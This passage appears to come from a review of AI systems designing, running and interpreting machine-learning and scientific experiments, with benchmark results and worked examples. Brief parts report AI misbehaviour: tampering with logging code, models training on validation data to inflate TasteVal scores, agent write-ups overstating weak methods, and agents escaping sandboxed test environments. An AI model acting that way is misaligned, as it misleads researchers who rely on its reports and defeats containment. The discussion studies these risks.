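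Bengio and colleagues want to use the calculation without building a system that pursues information on its own. There are too many possible experiments to score them all, so they propose training two neural networks. One estimates the information gain of an experiment from its description, and the other generates experiments.

The estimator learns from simulated examples. An exploratory version of the generator proposes an experiment. The Scientist AI then samples a theory according to the theories' current probabilities, and samples an outcome assuming that this theory is true. The training target is

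log₂ [P(outcome | theory) / P(outcome)]

For example, suppose the sample is experiment 1 with the tolerance theory. A positive result gives log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.85 bits. A negative result gives log₂(0.1 / 0.5), or −2.32 bits, because it would point towards the wrong theory. The average is

0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 ≈ 0.53

which is the expected information gain in the table. The estimator sees only the description of the experiment, so the best it can do is predict this average.

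The generator then learns to propose experiments with higher estimated gains more often. If the probability were proportional to the estimated gain, the generator would propose experiment 1 about 95% of the time, experiment 2 about 5% of the time and experiment 3 never. Occasionally proposing a lower-scoring experiment is useful if the estimates are unreliable.

*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) describes a small system that also trains a language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to choose experiments. The model proposes four interventions at a time, such as setting one variable to 1.3. The system tries each one, gives the resulting data to a copy of the learner, and scores the proposal by how much the copy improves. This works when experiments are quick simulations, but when each one takes a day, trying every candidate uses up the time that choosing was meant to save. The Scientist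 AI design avoids these trials by predicting outcomes, so the accuracy of its predictions limits how well it can choose.

Bengio and colleagues worry that an AI designing real experiments might tamper with its sources of information, for instance by changing the logging code so that every run seems to give a decisive result. They propose excluding such tampering from the experiments the AI may consider, and having it reason about a hypothetical world in which its own computations are not part of the experiment. They would also use the Scientist AI as a guardrail against dangerous or unethical experiments.

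The formula already gives some protection against tampering, because a faked log would look the same whichever theory was true, so its expected information gain is 0, as in experiment 3. Tampering becomes worthwhile if the system is rewarded for how certain it becomes afterwards, or if the estimate of information gain is wrong. It is easy to rule out when the experiments come from a fixed menu, but much harder when each experiment is a new program, because someone has to recognise the tampering in the code.

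### Questions that observation cannot settle

For some questions, collecting more observations has an information gain of exactly 0. Suppose large weight updates and high losses tend to occur together in the logs of past training runs. Either may cause the other.

Let X be the size of the updates and Y the loss, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The two theories might be

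Y = 0.8X + noise

X = 0.8Y + noise

If the noise follows a bell curve with a variance of 0.36 in both cases, the two theories predict the same distribution of data, with a correlation of 0.8 between X and Y. Every log is equally probable under both, so no number of logs could distinguish them. But if a researcher forces X to be 2, Y will average 1.6 under the first theory and 0 under the second.

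Observation can settle the direction of some causal links. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) explains that the informative pattern is two unconnected causes with a shared effect. For example, a high learning rate or a bad batch of data can crash a training run. The two are unrelated overall, but among crashed runs, bad data is more likely when the learning rate was low. This pattern identifies the crash as the effect. Observation cannot distinguish two causal structures that link the same pairs of variables and contain the same patterns of this kind.

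Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, worked out how many experiments it takes to identify every causal link among N variables. Randomising a variable cuts it off from its usual causes. This shows what the variable influences but hides what influences it. With more than two variables, randomising one at a time can take up to N − 1 experiments. If researchers can randomise any number at once, they need at most

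⌊log₂ N⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down. For 8 variables, that is 4 experiments instead of 7. For 1,000 variables, it is 10 instead of 999.

A simple scheme shows why so few experiments are enough. Researchers number eight variables from 0 to 7 in binary (000 to 111). The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the second and third experiments do the same for the second and third digits. Any two variables differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and leaves the other free to respond. But all three experiments randomise variable 111, which hides its causes. To help reveal them, the researchers add a fourth round in which they only observe.

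The result assumes no hidden common causes, no biased sampling, no feedback, and enough data to tell which variables are related. Training a neural network violates the no-feedback assumption, because each update changes the loss and the loss shapes the next update. Still, the scheme shows that choosing interventions and performing them are separate tasks, because someone without any access to the system under study can write the whole plan before the first experiment.

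When the plan has to adapt, whoever chooses the experiments needs to see what their own choices led to. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, asked 306 people to work out which of four objects switched on a machine, and whether any one of them was enough or all had to be present. With 16 possible sets of objects and two rules, there were 32 hypotheses, or 5 bits of uncertainty. A test that reduced the number of possible hypotheses from N₁ to N₂ gained

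log₂(N₁ / N₂)

bits.

When all the right objects had to be present, 69% of people who chose their own tests identified them, compared with 45% of people who only watched. A third group chose tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% succeeded. It seems fine to let a person or program run the experiments for an AI, provided each result goes back to the AI with the request that produced it.

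Samiei and colleagues also tested six language models. Under the same rule, GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials, while 34 of 51 people who chose their own tests did so. The other five models succeeded in between 1 and 15 trials. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally did worse than the top people, but they had selected those people because they had perfect scores.

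### Learning to experiment by reading

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that systems which only fit observed data, such as a model trained only on text, can learn how to experiment without ever having run an experiment. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had argued that such systems cannot get beyond associations.

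A neural network learned to imitate records of an expert program working on systems of five variables. The program set each variable in turn to see what happened, then used what it had learned to make a chosen variable as large as possible. Variable D never influenced variable E in training, but in the test D was a main influence on E, and the network could intervene for itself. It discovered the new link through its own experiments and used it almost perfectly. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the network learned to experiment only on those five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

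Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond predicting text. It had to find out whether colour, shape or texture mattered in a game. After four worked examples covering two of these, it could handle the third, but only if the prompt included explanations or reasoning.

The likely reason is that much of what people write describes interventions. A scientific paper reports what happened when someone changed something, so a model can learn about the effects of interventions by reading it. This is encouraging for the Scientist AI because it means a system can learn to choose experiments without being rewarded for real-world results. The evidence is limited, though. The systems were tiny, the expert was pursuing a goal in the second half of each record, and Lampinen and colleagues expected actively trained models to develop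 more robust strategies.

Language models have done worse in later tests. Deb and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 noisy data on systems of four to seven variables and allowed them a small number of interventions. They scored the causal arrows each model proposed, penalizing both wrong and missing arrows. Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 22.9%, about the same as random guessing at 23.6%. A standard algorithm that intervened on whichever variable had the most undecided links scored 42.7%. Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better, at 36.1%, when it couldn't intervene, so it may have had trouble using the results of its interventions.

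*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had fallen. Each system had about 25 controls. A model had 15 experiments to find a fix and explain the cause. The table shows how four of the 12 models did in one attempt at each of 54 systems.

| Model | Tested a relevant control on its own | Ran a fix that worked | Recommended a fix that worked | Also explained the cause |
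|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

The GPT-6 models nearly always tested a relevant control but often missed the right dose or a second control that the fix needed. No model fixed a system with two independent causes more than 6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models tested, yet it scored up to 90% in a separate test by Chen and colleagues, where the question specified the effect or decision to investigate, so investigating a given question is evidently a different skill from working out which question to ask.

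A short script did almost as well as the best model. It ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, then tested them in turn. It found a working fix for 51% of the systems, against 53% for GPT-6 Astra over three attempts and 13% for random choices. So ordinary code can handle much of the choice of experiment. But Chen and colleagues assigned the controls' roles at random to make background knowledge unreliable. The models would probably have a larger advantage over the script on real greenhouses, where it helps to know what fertiliser does.

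### Experimental judgement against experts

*TasteVal*, which P-Zero Research published in October 2026, compares how well models and human experts choose machine-learning experiments. Its eight tasks are secret, but one discarded task gives an idea of them. The goal is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

The model under test acts as the Researcher. It describes an experiment in words, and a separate Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. A monitor rejects descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours on one H100 chip or 120 hours have passed.

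P-Zero Research also recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same Coder and budgets but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is the compute multiplier:

multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach a score / model's GPU-hours to reach the same score

The comparison measures how long the expert and the model each take to reach the final score of whichever did worse. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Models far from the experts' level are first compared with a model closer to their own level, and the ratios are multiplied. A second measure compares final scores regardless of speed, with 0 for a naive solution and 1 for the expert's.

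| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human expert | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
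| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' computing time to match them, and its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The comparison is demanding because it sets a model's average over six runs per task against the best human attempt. But with only eight tasks the intervals are wide, and Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1. Its final scores were only 14% better than the experts'. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months, while their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months.

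Letting the model run its own experiments made little difference. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs and 0.84 when it acted only as the Researcher. The uncertainty is large enough to hide a moderate effect in either direction, and doing both jobs cost about half as much. In preliminary tests, the older models o1 and o3 did equally well when the scaffold only showed them the task and past results and prompted them for the next experiment. This suggests that choosing experiments needs few affordances of its own, although o1 and o3 were far below the experts either way.

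More reasoning raised Opus 5.0's multiplier from 0.58 at low effort to 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. In a version that made it keep thinking while experiments ran, the model often wrote down numerical predictions and criteria for stopping a run early. This version was about 1.4 times as efficient as the standard one at maximum effort, though the difference could be due to chance.

The experts still had some better habits. The strongest began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different random seed. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. None of the 540 model submissions that P-Zero Research classified, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component new to the literature.

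*TasteVal* doesn't directly measure information-seeking, because its tasks reward a high score rather than a correct theory. A Researcher may run an experiment because it expects a good score, even if it learns little from it. Rewarding scores also creates a motive to cheat. Some models broke the rules, most often by training on the validation data meant to measure their progress. This is a simple form of tampering with the source of information. Audits found no such violations in the final submissions of the four leading models.

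In four tasks, P-Zero Research hid the scoring method and the validation data, leaving only a modified description of the task. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts in the baseline could still see their scores. But the models built their own tests in response in almost every run, and Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly. A clear measure of success seems to make it easier to choose experiments. People supply that measure in most of *TasteVal*, and they also supply the research problem.

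## Running experiments as code in a sandbox

Running an experiment requires affordances, because understanding alone can't produce a new measurement. But in machine learning an experiment is a program, and nearly all such programs need the same few things: files, data, a processor and permission to run. This suggests that affordances matter less in machine-learning research than in other sciences. The evidence supports this fairly well for small experiments and less well for large ones.

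### One cycle of the warmup experiment

Suppose an agent has to compare training without warmup to training with warmup over the first 5% of the run. The agent uses autoresearch, Karpathy's small program, with one graphics processor (GPU) and five minutes per run. The errors and scores in this example are invented.

The agent reads the training script, finds the line that sets the learning rate, and rewrites it so that the rate at step t is

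η_peak × min(1, t/W)

The agent then starts the run without warmup, setting W to 0. The program stops at once and prints an error message with the line number and the cause, division by zero. The agent adds a condition that skips the formula when W is 0 and restarts the run. Five minutes later the program prints a score of 1.012 bits per byte.

For the second run, the agent works out that 5% of 300 seconds is 15 and sets W to 15. But W counts steps, not seconds. If the run completes 1,000 steps, 15 of them take 4.5 seconds, which is 1.5% of training. Nothing crashes, and the program prints a plausible score for the wrong experiment. The agent will notice the mistake only if it compares the logged learning rates with the ones it intended. After doing so, it corrects W to 50, reruns the script, gets a score of 1.006, and records both scores with their settings.

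Fixing the first error takes little more than reading the message, but fixing the second requires understanding what the schedule should look like. Execution therefore needs intelligence as well as affordances.

Prime Intellect, the AI company behind *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published records of real cases from August 2026. One of its agents, built on Kimi K3, tried an optimizer called SOAP and got a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for the existing optimizer. The agent wrote a toy problem that needed no full training run and found that SOAP was slow there too. SOAP's updates were almost at right angles to the direction that would reduce the error, with a cosine of 0.015. The agent traced this to a running average that SOAP kept in outdated coordinates. Resetting the average raised the cosine to 0.47 and lowered the real loss to 3.57. Even with this fault fixed, SOAP was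 worse than the existing optimizer, so the agent rejected it with good reason.

Weaker models often treated crashes in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice gave up a useful technique because of scaling errors in its code.

### What the agent can reach

The warmup experiment uses four affordances: reading and writing files, executing code, using a processor and reading the training data. It needs no web access, money, robots or contact with people. Prime Intellect's sandbox came close to this minimum. An agent could see its own working directory, a read-only dataset and the installed Python software. The only outside connection was to the service that ran the language model, and the sandbox logged everything sent over it.

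To run an experiment, an agent needs files, data and permission to execute code. A fast processor helps but isn't essential, since a slower one can run the same script with a smaller model or a longer wait. Web access affects which experiments an agent thinks of more than whether it can run them. In an informal trial by Prime Intellect, agents with a tool for searching papers seemed slightly less creative than agents without it.

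The language model doesn't need to have any of these affordances. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes a loop in which the model first chooses whether to try a new approach, refine the current program or debug it, then writes the next program as text. Ordinary code, not the model, runs the program and returns the score and any error messages. With a strong model, the loop came close to gold-medal scores in machine-learning contests.

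Permission to execute code is a much broader affordance than read-only search. A search tool allows one kind of action, while a program can attempt anything the computer allows, including deleting files and opening network connections, which is why the code runs in a sandbox.

### Karpathy's loop as the minimal case

Autoresearch is about as small as an unattended research loop can be, with three important files. A person writes the instructions in one. The agent edits the second, a training script of about 630 lines, according to Verdent. The third, which prepares the data and calculates the score, never changes, so that experiments remain comparable, as the-harsh-vardhan (2026) explains in *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide*. An agent that could edit the third file could improve its score without improving the model.

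VibeCodeHQ, a website for programmers, describes how a session starts. The agent creates a new branch in the version history, reads the files, checks that the data is there and opens a results table. It then runs the unmodified script to get a baseline. The default model has 50.3 million parameters and uses about 45 gigabytes of GPU memory. The first ten steps don't count towards the five-minute limit because the program is still compiling. The script stops any run whose loss goes above 100.

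When a run ends, the script prints a few numbers, including the score, training time, peak memory use and the share of the chip's theoretical speed that the run achieved, according to *Autoresearch*, programmerraja's guide to the code. The agent uses the score to decide whether to keep its edit.

The five-minute time limit makes very different changes comparable. A bigger model completes fewer steps in that time, so it has to learn more per step to match a smaller one. But the limit also makes the results depend on the hardware. A faster chip completes more steps, so the best warmup length on one chip may not be the best on another.

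Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements that worked together, according to press coverage cited by Verdent, a company that sells coding agents. The improvements cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, about 11%. One experiment in 35 produced an improvement, a success rate that few people would accept if each experiment took a week.

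### What a laboratory needs

Laboratories can run experiments automatically too. Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast, could start about 1,000 experiments a day, more than three times as many as autoresearch can run on one GPU. So the number of experiments is not the main difference between a laboratory and a sandbox.

The larger difference is how widely the equipment can be reused. Adam's equipment suited experiments on yeast but would have been little use for testing Co-Scientist's ideas about liver fibrosis, which required organoids and people who knew how to grow them. An astronomer cannot perform most of the experiments that would be informative, even with a robot. By contrast, a GPU that trained a language model in the morning can train a dog breed classifier in the afternoon with only a new dataset.

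Faster chips can also shorten a training run, but an experiment on yeast has to wait for the yeast to grow. Robots can tend many cultures in parallel, which gives more results per day, but the first result still takes just as long. That wait matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the one before.

Mistakes in the laboratory are also harder to recover from. An agent can restore yesterday's training script in a second, but a contaminated culture is lost along with the time and materials that went into it. The cause can be harder to find too, because there is no error message with a line number. In laboratory science, gaining an affordance often means building or hiring something that serves only part of one field.

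### Medals under similar access

If almost every machine-learning experiment uses the same affordances, differences in results should come mainly from other factors. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) is a good way to check this. It uses 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. An agent receives each contest's description and data, trains models and submits a file of predictions. It wins a medal if its score would have earned one against the human competitors. In the largest contests, a bronze medal means finishing in the top 10%.

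The standard computer has one A10 chip, and the agent has 24 hours. It may not look up solutions online or write down answers from its own knowledge. A tool checks whether the file has the right format but doesn't reveal the score.

The first four scores in the table come from the public leaderboard of OpenAI's *MLE-bench*. The last comes from *Humanize MLE Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system in which two agents take turns on the same files.

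| Date | System | Language model | Chips and time limit | Contests with a medal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | One A10, 24 hours | 17% |
| June 2025 | ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | One A100, 12 hours | 29% |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | One V100, 12 hours | 35% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Two 4090s, 24 hours | 56% |
| October 2026 | Humanize MLE Agents | Two alternating agents | One A10, 6 hours | 78% |

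The medal rate more than quadrupled in two years, even though the last system ran for a quarter as long on the same type of chip as the first. R&D-Agent also beat ML-Master while using an older, slower chip.

Access was only roughly equal. *MARS* (2026) lists leaderboard entries that used anything from one V100 to two H100s, and says that ML-Master 2.0 had prepared on 407 other Kaggle contests. *Praxist* (2026) does not compare its results with the leaderboard because the entries followed different rules for their runs. Some contests also leak their answers. In a contest to predict which requests for free pizza succeed, a column in the data reveals the outcome. An entry from February 2026 scored 77.8%, but its developers disclosed that it had used leaks. The best entry without such a disclosure scored 61.3%.

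The systems changed along with the models, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Li and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison on 16 of the contests. With DeepSeek's own scaffold and six hours, DeepSeek-V4-Flash won medals in 16.7% of attempts and its successor, V4.1-Flash, in 77.1%. With three specialised scaffolds and 12 or 24 hours, the older model won medals in at most 25% of attempts. Because the contests are public, the newer model's training data may include more winning solutions, but that would still be a difference in what the model knows rather than in the actions available to it.

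Tam and colleagues gave three models the same loop and 100 attempts at each of ten contests. On a scale where 100 is the threshold for a gold medal, gpt-oss-120b scored 70.5, GPT-6 Luna 86.1 and GPT-6 Sol 93.2. The best of five ways of managing memory raised gpt-oss-120b to 76.1, still ten points behind GPT-6 Luna without it. (Lessons kept from earlier runs can make a larger difference: in *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), they raised one system's medal rate on the easier contests from 41% to 77%.)

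The model also matters when people do part of the work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 made as much progress in about 4.4 hours as those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 made in eight.

### Taking the processor away

Chan and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of removing compute, the processing power available for experiments. They ran GPT-4o with no GPU, with one GPU and with two.

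| GPUs | Contests with a medal |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1% |
| One | 8.7% |
| Two | 10.2% |

The differences between hardware setups are within the margin of error. In the logs that Chan and colleagues read, GPT-4o never tried to use the second GPU, so these results don't rule out that GPUs would help an agent that knew how to use them. Its agents also started programs that overloaded the computer's memory or disk, which ended their runs early.

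More freedom to act can even hurt performance. In the same study, GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of contests with AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle, but in only 4.4% and 0.8% with two general-purpose scaffolds that offered a variety of tools. One of these often opened files thousands of lines long, which filled the model's context window. Both tended to stop early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept prompting the model for improvements.

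Stronger systems benefit more from extra time. Raising GPT-4o's time limit from 24 hours to 100 increased its medal rate only from 8.7% to 11.8%. The newer system in *ScienceFlow* (2026) had earned medals in 35 of the 75 contests after four hours and in 54 by the end, counting a contest if at least one of three runs earned a medal.

Prime Intellect's tests show the same thing over longer periods. It gave 18 models the same task, cutting the number of steps needed to train a small GPT model to a fixed loss. Each run had eight H200 chips. The starting script needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600, so an agent that reached S steps had closed this share of the gap:

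(3,290 − S) / (3,290 − 2,600)

Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps in 24 hours, closing 41% of the gap, and 2,726 in almost nine days, closing 82%. Kimi K2.7 closed 7% in a day and got no further in a somewhat longer run. The models mostly found similar ideas but differed in how well they tested them. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps after a day, which is too little to explain the difference between the best and worst models.

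Medal counts may also hide some of the benefit of better hardware. If a second GPU moved an agent from the 50th percentile to the 80th in a large contest, its medal count would not change. Small differences near the top can also decide who wins a medal. In a contest to recognise cactuses in aerial photographs, described by Ko and colleagues, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1, and a submission that scores 0.99996 wins no medal. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) finds that losing such differences is a general weakness of tests that reduce a run to pass or fail. On one programming test, models that tied on passes differed more than tenfold in the quantity that the scoring discarded.

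### Plenty of compute and little discovery

Kaggle contests reward good engineering with known methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether agents could invent a new one. The research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for a new technique for post-training, the stage that improves a language model after it has learned to predict text. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper on that method or could reach the internet. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough for 36,000 runs as long as autoresearch's.

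Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the method's slower training and leaving out gains from repeated near-identical runs. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models had thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, so a lack of basic affordances is unlikely to be the main reason they fell short of the human method.

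Epoch AI partly tested whether the models fell short because they lacked an affordance, internet access, by giving Fable 5 the text of the human paper. Fable 5 still didn't match the paper's result, and neither did newer models that seemed to have memorised the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method based on a partial reimplementation. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the paper's technique but gave up after several negative experiments.

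Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. An agent can have every affordance it needs to run an experiment and still implement the method badly or abandon it too soon. However, the study covers only one method and provides little evidence about how the same models would do on others. Prime Intellect also found originality lacking, since none of its 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

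### When compute runs short

Unlike the other affordances in a sandbox, compute runs out. A second GPU can double the number of experiments, but duplicating a dataset adds nothing to an experiment.

Repeated attempts can also make up for a weaker model. Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4o won a medal in 17.0% of contests when given six attempts at each, about the same as o1-preview's 16.9% with one attempt. This works only if there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded. A scoring program can easily do that for a contest, but nobody has a program that can do it for explanations of why warmup helps.

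Searching by experiment takes a lot of compute even with small models. In an earlier trial, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents used about 14,000 H200-hours on roughly 10,000 runs. The better agent lowered the human record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, a 2% improvement.

Work closer to the development of large models needs far more compute per attempt. OpenRSI, an open research group, has published sample tasks that take between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run. The largest would take about 2.4 years on one H100, and Epoch AI's budget would have covered only about half of the smallest. Such research is out of reach for an agent with one GPU, however intelligent it is, much as organoid research was for Adam.

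Large computing clusters are also harder to use than a sandbox. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI found that its agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks but did considerably worse at launching training runs. Launching a run takes one command in autoresearch, but on a shared cluster it may involve queues, permissions and many machines that must work together. This probably explains part of the difference. The agents themselves also cost money, and OpenAI's median spending on coding agents was $2,400 a day in October 2026, with the heaviest users spending $23,000 or more.

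Researchers with little compute usually test ideas on small models and hope the results hold for larger ones. Sometimes they do. The Muon optimizer came out of the same kind of speed contest that Prime Intellect used, and developers later trained very large models with it. But Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods found this way will scale. An agent limited to short runs may pick the wrong warmup length even with clean logs and correct code. More reasoning or more five-minute runs can't fully replace a long training run.

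### Effects outside the sandbox

Bengio and colleagues noted that a sandboxed AI can still affect the world through the people who read its output. They may put an agent's code into a product or devote a month of cluster time to its best idea. When they do, the agent's report is also an affordance, and a more powerful one than editing a training script.

The accuracy of the agent's report matters a great deal. In Epoch AI's study, both write-ups made weak methods look new and effective, so researchers had to check every result. Checking uses up some of the time that automated execution saves. A scaffold that copies scores from the logs can keep an agent from misstating a number, but it cannot check whether the agent described the experiment fairly.

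A sandbox can fail. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 1* that in 2026 AI agents escaped test environments meant to contain them, though Prime Intellect's automated monitor, which checked each run every hour, found no escapes in hundreds of reports. The range of things code can do makes it useful for research but also creates this risk. A program has no natural limit like that of Adam's robotic arms, which could do little except handle yeast.

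## Interpreting the results

In the warmup example, the run without warmup scored 1.012 bits per byte and the run with it scored 1.006. Interpreting that gap of 0.006 involves several tasks, and a system can be good at one and bad at another.

### From two scores to a conclusion

Checking the measurement means making sure the experiment tested what the researcher intended. The agent in the example did this when it compared the logged learning rates with the ones it wanted. *AutoMOOSE* (2026) describes a system for running physics simulations that gives this job to a separate "Skeptic" agent. Another agent checks whether a simulation ran, and the Skeptic checks whether the result obeys the relevant physical laws.

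Computing the statistics means working out how easily chance could produce the result. Suppose the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.005. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of

0.005 × √2 ≈ 0.007

so a gap of at least 0.006, in one direction or the other, would appear about 40% of the time even if warmup did nothing. With six runs of each kind, chance would produce such a gap between the averages only about 4% of the time.

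Weighing rival explanations means asking what else could have caused the gap. For example, warmup may have helped only because the peak learning rate was too high, in which case lowering the rate might work just as well.

The last task is to state a conclusion no stronger than the evidence. Six pairs of runs could support the claim that this warmup helped this model in five-minute runs at this peak learning rate, but not the claim that warmup helps language models in general.

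### Good analysis, weaker synthesis

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal from a scientist, works for up to 12 hours and writes reports that cite code or a paper for every statement. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked expert scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers behind them. The counts shown here are the only ones that fit the published percentages.

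| Kind of statement | Number | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 79.4% |

With only 19 synthesis statements, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. The figures also date from 2025, and models have improved a lot since then.

One of Kosmos's findings shows how a sound analysis can lead to too strong a conclusion. In the brains of cooled mice, levels of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, had risen while levels of their precursors had fallen. Kosmos concluded that the cells were recycling old material. It ruled out that they were making nucleotides from scratch, because nucleotide levels did not rise and fall with the ingredients. But the data recorded amounts at a single moment, which don't show how fast the cells were producing nucleotides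 by either route. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that the data could not settle the question.

Agents can also run a check without explaining what it is for. A task in *FrontierPhysics* (2026) concerned a spectrometer, an instrument that distinguishes wavelengths of light. The agents correctly calculated how quickly its response changes with wavelength and whether similar responses recur at distant wavelengths. In two of three attempts, they never explained why the second calculation matters. It matters because a spectrometer whose response repeats at regular intervals can confuse distant wavelengths even if it distinguishes nearby ones.

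An agent may think of the right rival explanation and still reject it for bad reasons. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent, built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that tested a hypothesis on artificial data. No model exceeded 85% accuracy, so the agent declared the hypothesis refuted. It considered whether its artificial data might be harder than real data, but dismissed the idea with irrelevant comparisons. An earlier version of the artificial data had given 100% accuracy, which was strong evidence for the explanation the agent rejected.

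*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) found a similar problem in agents looking for a way to tell particles apart by timing. Four of the 15 agents defended their chosen measure with physics that their own data contradicted. One agent correctly rejected a false claim planted in its instructions, but then made three claims about its own measure that its own tables contradicted.

### A simulator with missing physics

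*SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) tested whether agents notice when a fit that looks good gives the wrong answer. The agent studies a plate of unknown material. A heater warms the front of the plate, and air cools the back. The agent must report three properties, including the plate's conductivity (how easily heat flows through it). For each, it gives a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. It starts with the results of one experiment, can design four more, and has a simulator to fit to the data.

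In 38 of the 93 tasks, the simulator lacks some of the plate's physics, such as a glued joint or a conductivity that rises with temperature. Weston and colleagues know the true values because the plate is itself a more detailed simulation. In one example, the agent's simulator seemed to fit almost perfectly, but its conductivity was 12% too low. The mistake showed in the remaining errors, which formed a pattern and reached about 25 times the measurement noise.

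The score for a range from l to u, measured on a logarithmic scale, is

(u − l) + 40 × distance by which the range misses the truth

and lower is better. If the true conductivity is 0.70, a range of 0.68 to 0.72 scores 0.025. A vague range of 0.35 to 1.40 scores 0.60, while a confident but wrong range of 1.15 to 1.25 scores 8.66. An agent therefore does best by reporting its real uncertainty.

The table shows results for the tasks with missing physics.

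| Model and reasoning effort | Ranges containing the truth | Named the missing physics | Ran a low-power experiment | Median tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, default | 99% | 89% | 50% | 20,800 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 94% | 66% | 70% | 3,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 93% | 93% | 18% | 75,700 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, default | 62% | 35% | 8% | 3,500 |

Low-power experiments help because some of the missing physics hardly matters when the plate stays cool. In a practice task where conductivity rose with temperature, Opus 5.5 ran every experiment at high power. A straight line through its two results would have given 0.71 at room temperature, where the true value was 0.70, but it reported 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. Astra added lower-power experiments and reported 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.72.

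A model can explain an error without correcting it. When Opus 5.5 named the missing physics at default effort, its ranges contained the true value only 77% of the time. Astra's ranges contained the true value 82% of the time even when it failed to name the missing physics.

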